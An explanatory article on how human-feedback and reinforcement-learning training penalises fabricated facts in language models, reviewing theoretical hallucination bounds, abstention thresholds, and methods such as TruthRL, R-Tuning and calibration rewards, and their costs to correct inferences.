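# How training with human feedback and adversarial data penalises fabrication in language models, and what it does to new correct inferences

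## Fabricated facts, unsupported extrapolation and new correct inferences

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it is plausible and wrong, such as an incorrect birthday or a reference to a journal article that does not exist, and some of it draws a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Hallucination is the umbrella term for plausible output that is false or unsupported. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases that they believed to be real.

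Developers train against hallucination with human comparisons, automatic fact checks and examples chosen to expose errors. Each method lowers the reward for claims that a person or program has judged false or unsupported. One objection is that this training also suppresses new correct inferences, because no existing source states them. Whether it does depends on which kinds of claim are penalised, and the word "hallucination" is used for several kinds.

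### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage from a large corpus and outputs a probability for each candidate next token (a word or part of a word). An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that follows in the passage more probable. Over whole texts, this amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log q(x) over the corpus, where q(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x. No statement in the corpus is labelled true or false, as OpenAI notes in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its article announcing a research paper of the same name. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text in the manner of the texts it was trained on.

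Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a much smaller set of demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs a prompt with a good response written by a person or a stronger model. Training on these turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The model still learns by imitation, because the loss falls when the model gives the demonstrated answer a higher probability, and the set contains no wrong answers marked as wrong.

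In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored better than the policy's usual response to the same prompt and lowers the probability of those that scored worse, so the average reward rises. The score may come from a program that compares the answer with a key, or from a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's comparisons between responses to predict which one people prefer. At this stage, a false statement can count against the model if the scoring procedure detects it, and many of the penalties on fabrication are applied this way. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together make up post-training.

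### Truth and support

Writers on hallucination often conflate whether a claim is true with whether anything supports it. A fabricated fact is a specific false claim, such as an invented date or citation, stated as if known. An unsupported extrapolation is a conclusion that goes beyond what the available evidence or argument warrants, even if it later proves true. A novel correct inference is a true conclusion that can be reached from the information the model has, but that appears in no source available to the model or its checker. An unsupported extrapolation and a novel correct inference can look the same because neither appears in any reference, and they can be distinguished only by how the model reached them.

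Support for a claim can come from the training data, if the corpus stated the claim or contained enough to settle it. It can also come from the prompt, if a document the user supplied states or implies the claim, or from an argument in the response whose steps someone can check. A claim may have one kind of support and lack the others, so "unsupported" means little unless the writer specifies which kind is missing.

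Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, show how much the verdict depends on this choice. In one example, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation would probably call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher in open-domain question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to fix a reference world model (the facts and rules that count as true), a view function (which part of it the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source wins when two disagree). Together these determine whether each claim is true, false or unknown, and a response contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

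The value "unknown" matters most for new inferences, and definitions of hallucination conflict on how to treat it. For Liu and colleagues, an unknown claim is not automatically a hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, counts a response as a factuality hallucination if it appears factual but known real-world evidence cannot verify it. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, likewise counts unverifiable information that a model presents as fact. A checker that follows the surveys passes a claim only if a source confirms it (a support test), while one that follows Liu and colleagues fails a claim only if a source conflicts with it (a contradiction test). A truth that nobody has written down fails the support test but passes the contradiction test, unless the sources are mistaken, as they sometimes are. Kalai and Vempala observe that what counts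 as factual may change when discoveries overturn old theories.

Established labels sort hallucinations mainly by what they conflict with. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents information in the source document and extrinsic if it adds information that a reader could not infer from the document. Both are closed-domain hallucinations in Kalai and Vempala's terms, because the model has a specific source to work from. They call a hallucination open-domain if the output lacks a factual basis in the training data. Other writers distinguish faithfulness to the prompt or context from factuality with respect to the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap between these schemes as a sign that the field is still settling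 its categories.

The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, uses it for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. A true detail added to a summary, which was an extrinsic hallucination under the 2020 definition, is therefore not a hallucination under the 2025 one. None of these pairs of labels covers support by argument, which is the kind a new inference needs.

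### Five cases

The table applies the two questions to cases on which the labels disagree.

| Case | True? | Support in training data | Support in the prompt | Support from an argument | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | No | No | No | No | Fabricated fact |
| Lucky guess at a birthday | Yes | No | No | No | True but unsupported |
| True fact added to a summary | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unsupported by the source document only |
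| Correct conjecture stated as established | Yes | Partial | No | Incomplete | Unsupported extrapolation |
| Correct proof of an unpublished theorem | Yes | Premises only | No | Yes | Novel correct inference |

Invented citations are the easy case because any reasonable checker rejects them, whether it tests claims for truth or for support. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different wrong title and a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007), when he had finished it in 2001. Two also named the wrong university instead of Carnegie Mellon.

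Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and answers "September 10". OpenAI puts the chance that such a guess is correct at 1 in 365. If it is correct, the claim is true but unsupported. Kalai and colleagues divide plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, so they class the correct guess as valid. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* has a more fitting category, "procedural hallucination", for responses whose statements are all correct but which the model reached by flawed reasoning or without evidence in its training data. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is true, the lucky guess receives full reward.

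In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a BBC article described Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. Both the human-written reference summary and a fine-tuned GPT model's summary gave the year as 2016, which was correct but counts as a hallucination under the strict definition. The GPT summary also named a nonexistent Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, so the same sentence contained both background knowledge and a fabrication. Maynez and colleagues wanted to tolerate additions that are factual and improve the summary, but reported that researchers had no consensus on this. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) agree in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that such additions could improve summaries.

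Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge five single-sentence summaries of each of 500 articles, four written by different systems and one by a person. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these were extrinsic, meaning that they added information the article didn't support, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. A rule that failed every unsupported addition would therefore have penalised far more false additions than true ones in those systems. But the systems date from 2020 or earlier, and the pretrained ones had the highest share of true additions, so we can infer little about current models from this ratio.

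A correct conjecture stated as established contains two claims: the mathematical statement, which is true but not yet proved, and the claim that mathematicians have established it, which is a fabricated fact. If the model asserts the statement flatly, without saying whether it has been proved, it is making an unsupported extrapolation. Liu and colleagues insist that a checker must treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims. They would leave the hedged version outside their framework unless it includes a number, such as a 70% probability, that evidence could refute. A model has no reason to hedge unless the penalty respects this difference, which lets the model keep the conjecture and drop the false claim that it has been established.

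The proof of an unpublished theorem is the key test of the charge that training against fabrication also penalises new correct inferences. No source contains the theorem, but every step of the proof follows from axioms or known results, and a reader can check each one. Maynez and colleagues exempt anything that can be inferred from the source document, and their exemption extends naturally to a body of literature. The formula for procedural hallucination in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, however, includes any true statement that no single training instance entails or supports. Read literally, it may therefore class a correct theorem as a hallucination if the proof joins lemmas from two different papers. This is probably unintended, but an automatic checker applies the rule as written. A checker would find no support for the theorem by looking it up, and would have to read the proof to find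 any.

### Why error-free data still lead to fabrication

Some hallucinations repeat errors in the training data, such as popular misconceptions. Kalai and Vempala, and later Kalai and colleagues, argue that models would still hallucinate a good deal about facts that follow no pattern, even if every training text were true. OpenAI gives an analogy from image recognition, where an algorithm can learn to label photographs of pets "cat" or "dog", but even an advanced one will fail to label them with the pets' birthdays, because nothing in the picture determines the date. In text, spelling follows patterns a model can learn, but rarely mentioned personal details are like the birthdays.

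Kalai and colleagues make this precise by reducing one problem to another: they show that a model which generates few errors would also be good at telling valid text from invalid text. Take the set of plausible strings and divide it into valid strings V and errors E. The training distribution p puts all its probability on V. The base model q may put some on E, and that amount, q(E), is its generative error rate, err. Now set a test, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from p, and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. To use the language model as a classifier, compute the probability q(x) that it gives to an item and answer "valid" if this exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Write err_iiv for the share of items that this classifier gets wrong. Then, for any base model,

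err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the strings above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives to the same strings.

The inequality follows from the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts a false string, the model generates that string with probability above 1/|E|, so every such mistake adds directly to err. If it rejects valid strings, some of the true text lies in the region where the model assigns low probabilities. A calibrated model places the same total probability in that region as the training distribution does. The valid strings there can hold at most |V|/|E| of it, since each has probability at most 1/|E|, and the rest must fall on errors. The factor of 2 appears because half of the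 test items are valid and half are false.

In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala sums the theorem up roughly as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". He adds that this summary is incomplete, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The inequality allows for such a model because it matches the training distribution badly, so its δ is large and the bound no longer implies that the model hallucinates.

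### Birthdays that appear once

The bound matters only where classification is hard, and Kalai and colleagues construct a setting where it must be hard. In their Arbitrary Facts model, each prompt (say, a request for one person's birthday) has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of every other prompt. The training data give either that answer or "I don't know". One person's birthday gives no information about another's, so a model cannot infer a birthday missing from its training data.

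An estimator devised by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953, helps predict how often the model will be asked for a birthday that was not in its training data. The probability that the next draw from a distribution is new is close to the fraction of past draws that appeared exactly once, because a past draw is absent from the rest of the sample if and only if it appeared exactly once. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

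The bound is approximate because the full theorem, which holds with probability at least 99%, subtracts three amounts from the singleton rate: 2 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt; (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples; and δ. For birthdays, the first is 2/364, about half a percentage point. The second is about 1.5 points with a hundred million training examples, which leaves a guaranteed minimum error rate of around 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. With only a million examples, the second is close to 12 points and the minimum falls below 8%. The bound also assumes that questions arrive with the same frequencies as in the training data, so users will see fewer errors if they ask mostly about famous people and more if they ask mostly about obscure ones.

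The bound is nearly tight. Kalai and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model whose error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most a small sampling term.

This result extends that of Kalai and Vempala, who left out prompts and "I don't know" answers. They considered documents with at most one "factoid" each, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why, and showed that the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen exactly once, less miscalibration and some small terms. If half of all posts about lunches occur once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. Their proof needs the regularity assumption that, given the training data, all unseen factoids are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result with weaker variants of this assumption. It separates the claim that a calibrated model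 must sometimes hallucinate once the probability of unseen facts exceeds the error term from the claim that its hallucination rate then roughly equals that probability.

### What the bounds assume

The argument depends heavily on calibration. In the everyday sense, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and colleagues require much less, only agreement in total probability at a single threshold, which even a model that treats all strings as equally likely satisfies. They also explain why pretraining should produce this agreement. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by a common factor and renormalise. When the factor is 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to it has magnitude δ. If δ were not zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, and an optimiser able to make that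 change would already have made it.

The empirical evidence for this is thinner. Both papers reprint OpenAI's plot of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which shows good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem concerns generative calibration, which is different from calibration on a multiple-choice test. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how facts seen once, miscalibration and hallucination are related. They found that the coefficients vary a good deal with the model and the data, and they rely only on the qualitative pattern. It seems right to treat the 20% figure as qualitative too.

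None of this makes hallucination inevitable after post-training. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It avoids errors by giving up calibration, but it also loses nearly all breadth, the extent to which a model can produce all the valid statements in a domain. Post-training can move a model partly in this direction, although the usual benchmark scoring discourages this by rewarding guesses.

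The theorems also assume that the facts are arbitrary, which limits what they explain. Kalai and Vempala doubt that the theorems cover invented references, since most publications appear several times on the web, at least in CVs and indexes. They suggest limited model capacity as one alternative cause. They also exclude systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, whose truth follows from rules that a model could learn. They see no statistical reason for a model to err on such statements.

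A mathematical theorem is systematic in this sense. Its truth follows from premises that may all be in the training data, even if no document states it, so the singleton bound gives no reason to expect a model to get it wrong. Models do make mistakes in inference, but Kalai and colleagues attribute these to other causes. One is a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" across ten trials, answering 2 or 3, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the single D. Another is computational hardness. If a prompt asks a model to decrypt a message, the answer is fixed but no feasible computation can find it, and "I don't know" is a valid response. More computation solved the letter count, but it can't recover a birthday that the data never contained, so a model can avoid fabricating the date only by looking it up or abstaining.

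## When a penalty makes abstaining better than guessing

If the training data never contained someone's birthday, a model will say "I don't know" only if post-training has made that reply more probable than a guess. Supervised fine-tuning is poorly suited to this, because it treats all responses other than the demonstrated one the same, whether they are false dates or "I don't know". When the demonstrator knows facts that the model has no information about, the demonstrations may even train the model to give definite dates without that information.

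Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, so it can penalise a false "September 10". A well-known statement of this contrast is *Reinforcement learning from human feedback: Progress and challenges*, a 2023 lecture at Berkeley by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) cites the lecture.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested the effect of imitation alone by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on correct answers to questions from the benchmark CRAG. They then evaluated it on CRAG and three other question-answering benchmarks. When the model answered from memory, fine-tuning raised its average hallucination rate (the share of questions it answered wrongly) from 53.1% to 75.2%, lowered its accuracy from 32.1% to 24.8%, and stopped it from abstaining at all. With retrieved documents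 in the prompt, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and the hallucination rate by 4.8.

### The break-even point

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs k points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when p/(1 − p) > k, so answering pays when the odds of being right exceed the penalty. Kalai and colleagues set the penalty so that the break-even point falls at a chosen confidence threshold t:

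k = t/(1 − t)

The average reward for answering then simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only if p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues give 2 for t = 0.75, but this must be a mistake, because a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds. With the correct penalty of 3, an answer that is 90% likely to be right earns 0.6 points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

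Some researchers keep the penalty for an error at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining, a. A model with probability p of being correct then scores 2p − 1 on average if it answers, so answering is better than abstaining when p > (1 + a)/2. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining gives a threshold of 0.75, the same as a penalty of 3 with no reward for abstaining.

In both versions the decision depends only on p, so a policy that follows the rule also withholds true answers it is unsure of, including correct inferences.

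### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses

Most benchmarks don't penalise errors, which is equivalent to a threshold of zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. Abstaining always earns 0, while at least one answer has some chance of earning 1. Even the birthday guess, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

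"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores each response from 1 to 10, and the rubric may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

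Many developers use the same grading as a training reward. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. On a set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before this training and 8% after it. Across the four models and three sets, eleven of the twelve refusal rates were below 10% after training.

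Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini created the unanswerable problems by altering real ones, for example by deleting a necessary quantity. After this training, the base model Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. It also refused 94% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%, although all the training problems were mathematical.

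On solvable problems, errors and refusals both earn 0, so this reward doesn't penalise bad guesses there. It trains the model to detect missing information, and how many correct answers are lost depends on how well the model can do that. Suppose a share u of the problems is unanswerable and the model can't tell which. Refusing earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u)p, where p is the chance of solving a solvable problem. If u is 10%, refusing earns more only when p is below about 11%, but if u is 50%, it earns more whenever p is below 100%.

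The results roughly fit this calculation. With a 50% mix, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the 10% mix, most losses were between 0 and 5 points, which Song and colleagues call minimal, but the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. Errors in the data may explain some of the losses. Two of the authors reviewed a sample of the altered problems and judged only 87% unanswerable, so the training probably rewarded some refusals on problems that were still solvable.

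### How the penalty changes the policy

The threshold describes the best policy for a given reward, but training has to find that policy by trial and error. Wei and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm. For each question, the policy samples a group of responses, and the scoring procedure assigns each one a reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

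The table shows the advantages under three sets of rewards for an example group of eight responses to one question, of which two are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know".

| Reward: correct / wrong / abstention | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage: correct | Advantage: wrong | Advantage: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 / −1 / 0 | −0.38 | 0.86 | +1.60 | −0.73 | +0.44 |
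| 1 / −3 / 0 | −1.63 | 1.80 | +1.46 | −0.76 | +0.90 |

With right-or-wrong rewards, the update discourages the abstention exactly as much as an error. Giving both a reward of −1 would change nothing, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. A penalty for errors therefore has an effect only if it doesn't also apply to abstentions. In the second row, only errors are penalised, and the abstention's advantage becomes positive. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 hardly changes the advantage of a wrong answer, because the standard deviation also grows, but it doubles the advantage of abstaining.

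The second set of rewards has a threshold of 0.5, so the abstention's advantage is positive when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group and negative when the reverse is true. With five correct and two wrong, it would be −0.44. Wei and colleagues say that abstention is penalised in every group that contains an abstention and at least one correct answer, but the eight responses above are a counterexample. Abstentions did become rarer in such groups as their training went on. A likely reason is that correct answers gain probability fastest and come to outnumber the errors.

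GRPO can only reward abstentions that the policy samples. If all eight responses attempt an answer, the update compares those attempts with one another and does not reinforce abstaining, however large the penalty.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues, at Meta and two American universities, call their method TruthRL. It is GRPO with the rewards in the second row of the table: 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for an abstention. They trained on CRAG only and tested on CRAG and three other benchmarks, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Their main measure, which they call truthfulness, is accuracy minus the hallucination rate, so it equals the average reward that TruthRL maximises. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents in the prompt:

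| Training | CRAG: correct | CRAG: wrong | Four benchmarks: correct | Four benchmarks: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

The paper's abstract and conclusion use different baselines. The abstract compares TruthRL with the untrained model on CRAG, where hallucinations fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and truthfulness rose from 5.3% to 37.2%. The conclusion cites a 43.4% improvement in truthfulness and a 40.1% reduction in hallucinations without naming a baseline. Those figures match the percentage-point differences between TruthRL and supervised fine-tuning over the four benchmarks. Against the untrained model, the average reduction in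 hallucinations is 35.3 points.

The most informative comparison is with right-or-wrong GRPO, which differs from TruthRL only in scoring an abstention −1 instead of 0. Across the four benchmarks, removing the penalty for abstaining cut wrong answers by 28.9 points and correct answers by 7.8 points. TruthRL gave 6% fewer correct answers than right-or-wrong GRPO on CRAG, but 43% fewer on MuSiQue (15.0% of questions against 26.1%), whose questions require combining several facts in sequence. Some of the lost answers were surely lucky guesses, and errors on MuSiQue fell from 73.7% to 15.9%. But MuSiQue is also the benchmark that depends most on inference, so a threshold for abstaining can eliminate the most correct answers on questions that need the most reasoning.

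Training on the model's own current responses also made a large difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, left the CRAG hallucination rate at 43.7%, about the same as with no training. Collecting new pairs between rounds lowered the rate to 29.5% by the third round, but it rose again in the fourth.

#### What R-Tuning loses

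R-Tuning is an attempt to teach abstention by imitation. Wei and colleagues tested a version in which they sampled 256 responses to each training question and marked the question as outside the model's knowledge if none was correct. They then replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know" and applied ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Without retrieved documents, R-Tuning cut the average hallucination rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 53.1% to 33.5%, but accuracy also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%. TruthRL cut the hallucination rate to 20.5%, with an accuracy of 31.0%. R-Tuning reduced accuracy far more on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems not used in the training. The original model solved 83.0% of them. After R-Tuning it abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while after TruthRL it solved 84.6%.

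The refusals that R-Tuning taught for factual questions evidently carried over to problems the model could work out. The abstention labels may not be the whole cause, though, because plain supervised fine-tuning on the same questions also reduced the GSM8K score to 16.3%.

The labels also go out of date, since they record what the model could answer before training. Wei and colleagues tried them in TruthRL, giving a full point for abstaining on questions marked as outside the model's knowledge. Average truthfulness over the four benchmarks fell from 25.6% to 23.2%, which they attribute to the fixed labels.

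#### When the grader rejects correct answers

In the derivation, p was the probability of being correct, but the policy responds to the probability that the grader accepts the answer. Suppose the grader rejects every wrong answer and a share f of the correct ones. Answering then beats abstaining only if p(1 − f) exceeds t. With t = 0.5 and a grader that rejects half of all correct answers, the policy does no better by answering than by abstaining, even when it is certain to be right.

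Wei and colleagues used a language model to grade each response against the reference answer. When they replaced this grader with a simple rule-based check, the policy abstained on nearly every question. Its hallucination rate was 3.6% and its truthfulness was −3.6%, which implies that it answered almost nothing correctly. This probably happened because the rule rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. A grader that rejected correct conclusions because no reference contained them would create the same incentive to abstain.

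### Changing the reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also trained versions of TruthRL with an abstention reward of −0.5 or 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers on CRAG by 7.5 points and correct ones by 1.1. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points and correct ones by another 6.1. They conclude that 0 is best, but their measure gives abstentions no credit. If an abstention earned half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score slightly higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2.

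Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied this reward in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, using two smaller models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. They trained the models using GRPO with groups of eight responses. The questions came from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions with four options, and they added "I don't know" as a fifth. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

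| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

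The thresholds, given by (1 + a)/2, explain much of this pattern. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never beats guessing at a threshold of 0.25, and neither model abstained there. Without the fifth option, Granite answers 46.8% of the questions correctly, which is below the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.65. Unless it can tell which questions it is likely to get right, its best policy at those thresholds is to abstain on everything. Qwen answers 67.5% correctly without the fifth option, which is above every threshold in the table, and it kept answering most questions.

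Jha and colleagues report that rewards for abstaining from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without severely reducing accuracy. This doesn't hold for Granite, which abstained on 78% of questions at a reward of 0 and on all of them at 0.3. Even Qwen, at a reward of 0.3, gave 17.4 percentage points fewer correct answers than before training, along with 17.0 points fewer wrong ones. Some loss of correct answers is expected, because at that reward a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.65, so it should withhold answers that have an even chance of being right. The test set had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

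On open-ended competition maths problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training. About one group of eight in 400 would therefore contain an abstention, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model never abstained. Its wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34%, because it solved more problems.

Jha and colleagues tried to overcome this by first teaching abstention with supervised fine-tuning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model gave 35% correct and 26% wrong answers and abstained on the rest. They present this as a good trade-off because wrong answers halved relative to the original model, while accuracy fell by about 10 points. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, however,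 correct answers fell by 31 points and wrong answers by 8.

A version based on R-Tuning did worse. It gave about the same share of wrong answers as reinforcement learning alone (33.7%), but only 21.3% correct answers, compared with 66%. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the supervised stage, which left the model abstaining on about 60% of questions, a problem that reinforcement learning didn't correct. When they raised the abstention reward to 0, the model attempted only about 4% of the problems and got half of those wrong, so there was little sign that it chose the ones it could solve.

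### Rewarding accurate confidence

A policy that can only answer or abstain discards information, since an answer with a 60% chance of being right may be useful to a reader who knows that the chance is 60%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to give an answer together with a number q, its stated probability of being correct. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

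c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer given with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q = p, so the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. The reward therefore encourages both accuracy and honest confidence, as Damani and colleagues prove in their main theorem. Because p² is never negative, an uncertain answer given with honest confidence is never worse than silence. A conjecture with a 40% chance of being true loses 1.4 points on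 average under a penalty of 3, but earns 0.16 here if the model states its confidence as 40%.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. The same problem returns, even with the correctness term in place, if the Brier score is replaced with the logarithmic score, another common measure. Under that reward, a model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right would earn about −0.07 on average for giving that answer and stating 60% confidence, but 0 for giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The Brier score avoids this because it limits the loss from a confident error.

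Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, from which they had removed none, one or both of the two relevant ones. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Ordinary right-or-wrong training gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On maths problems, after separate training runs, the calibration error was 0.26 with ordinary training and 0.10 with RLCR, and accuracy was almost equal. Asking the ordinarily trained HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

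The calibration carried over only partly to other subjects. On six datasets outside the HotpotQA training, the original model had an average calibration error of 0.40, ordinary training raised it to 0.46, and RLCR lowered it to 0.21. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this is still large. They also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

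### Thresholds in the prompt and single claims

A model trained with one fixed penalty learns one threshold, but the right threshold depends on the use. Someone collecting ideas may want every plausible answer, while someone checking a drug dose may want only near-certain ones. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold t and the penalty in the prompt, as some exams state their penalty for wrong answers. A single model can then do best at every threshold by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds t. They call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can test it by comparing accuracy and error rates as t changes, without asking the model to state a probability.

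Training a model to do this has proved harder than specifying it. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put the target in the prompt, but its developers reported that the model didn't learn to behave differently at different targets, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). That paper proposes RLEC, which trains the model to choose between answering and abstaining according to the stated target, without a separate rule for turning confidence into a decision. *CalibraRL* (2026), which concerns answers based on retrieved documents, keeps the threshold implicit. It estimates the model's confidence from its token probabilities and penalises high-confidence errors more heavily. Its reward for abstaining depends on how the other sampled responses to the same question turned out.

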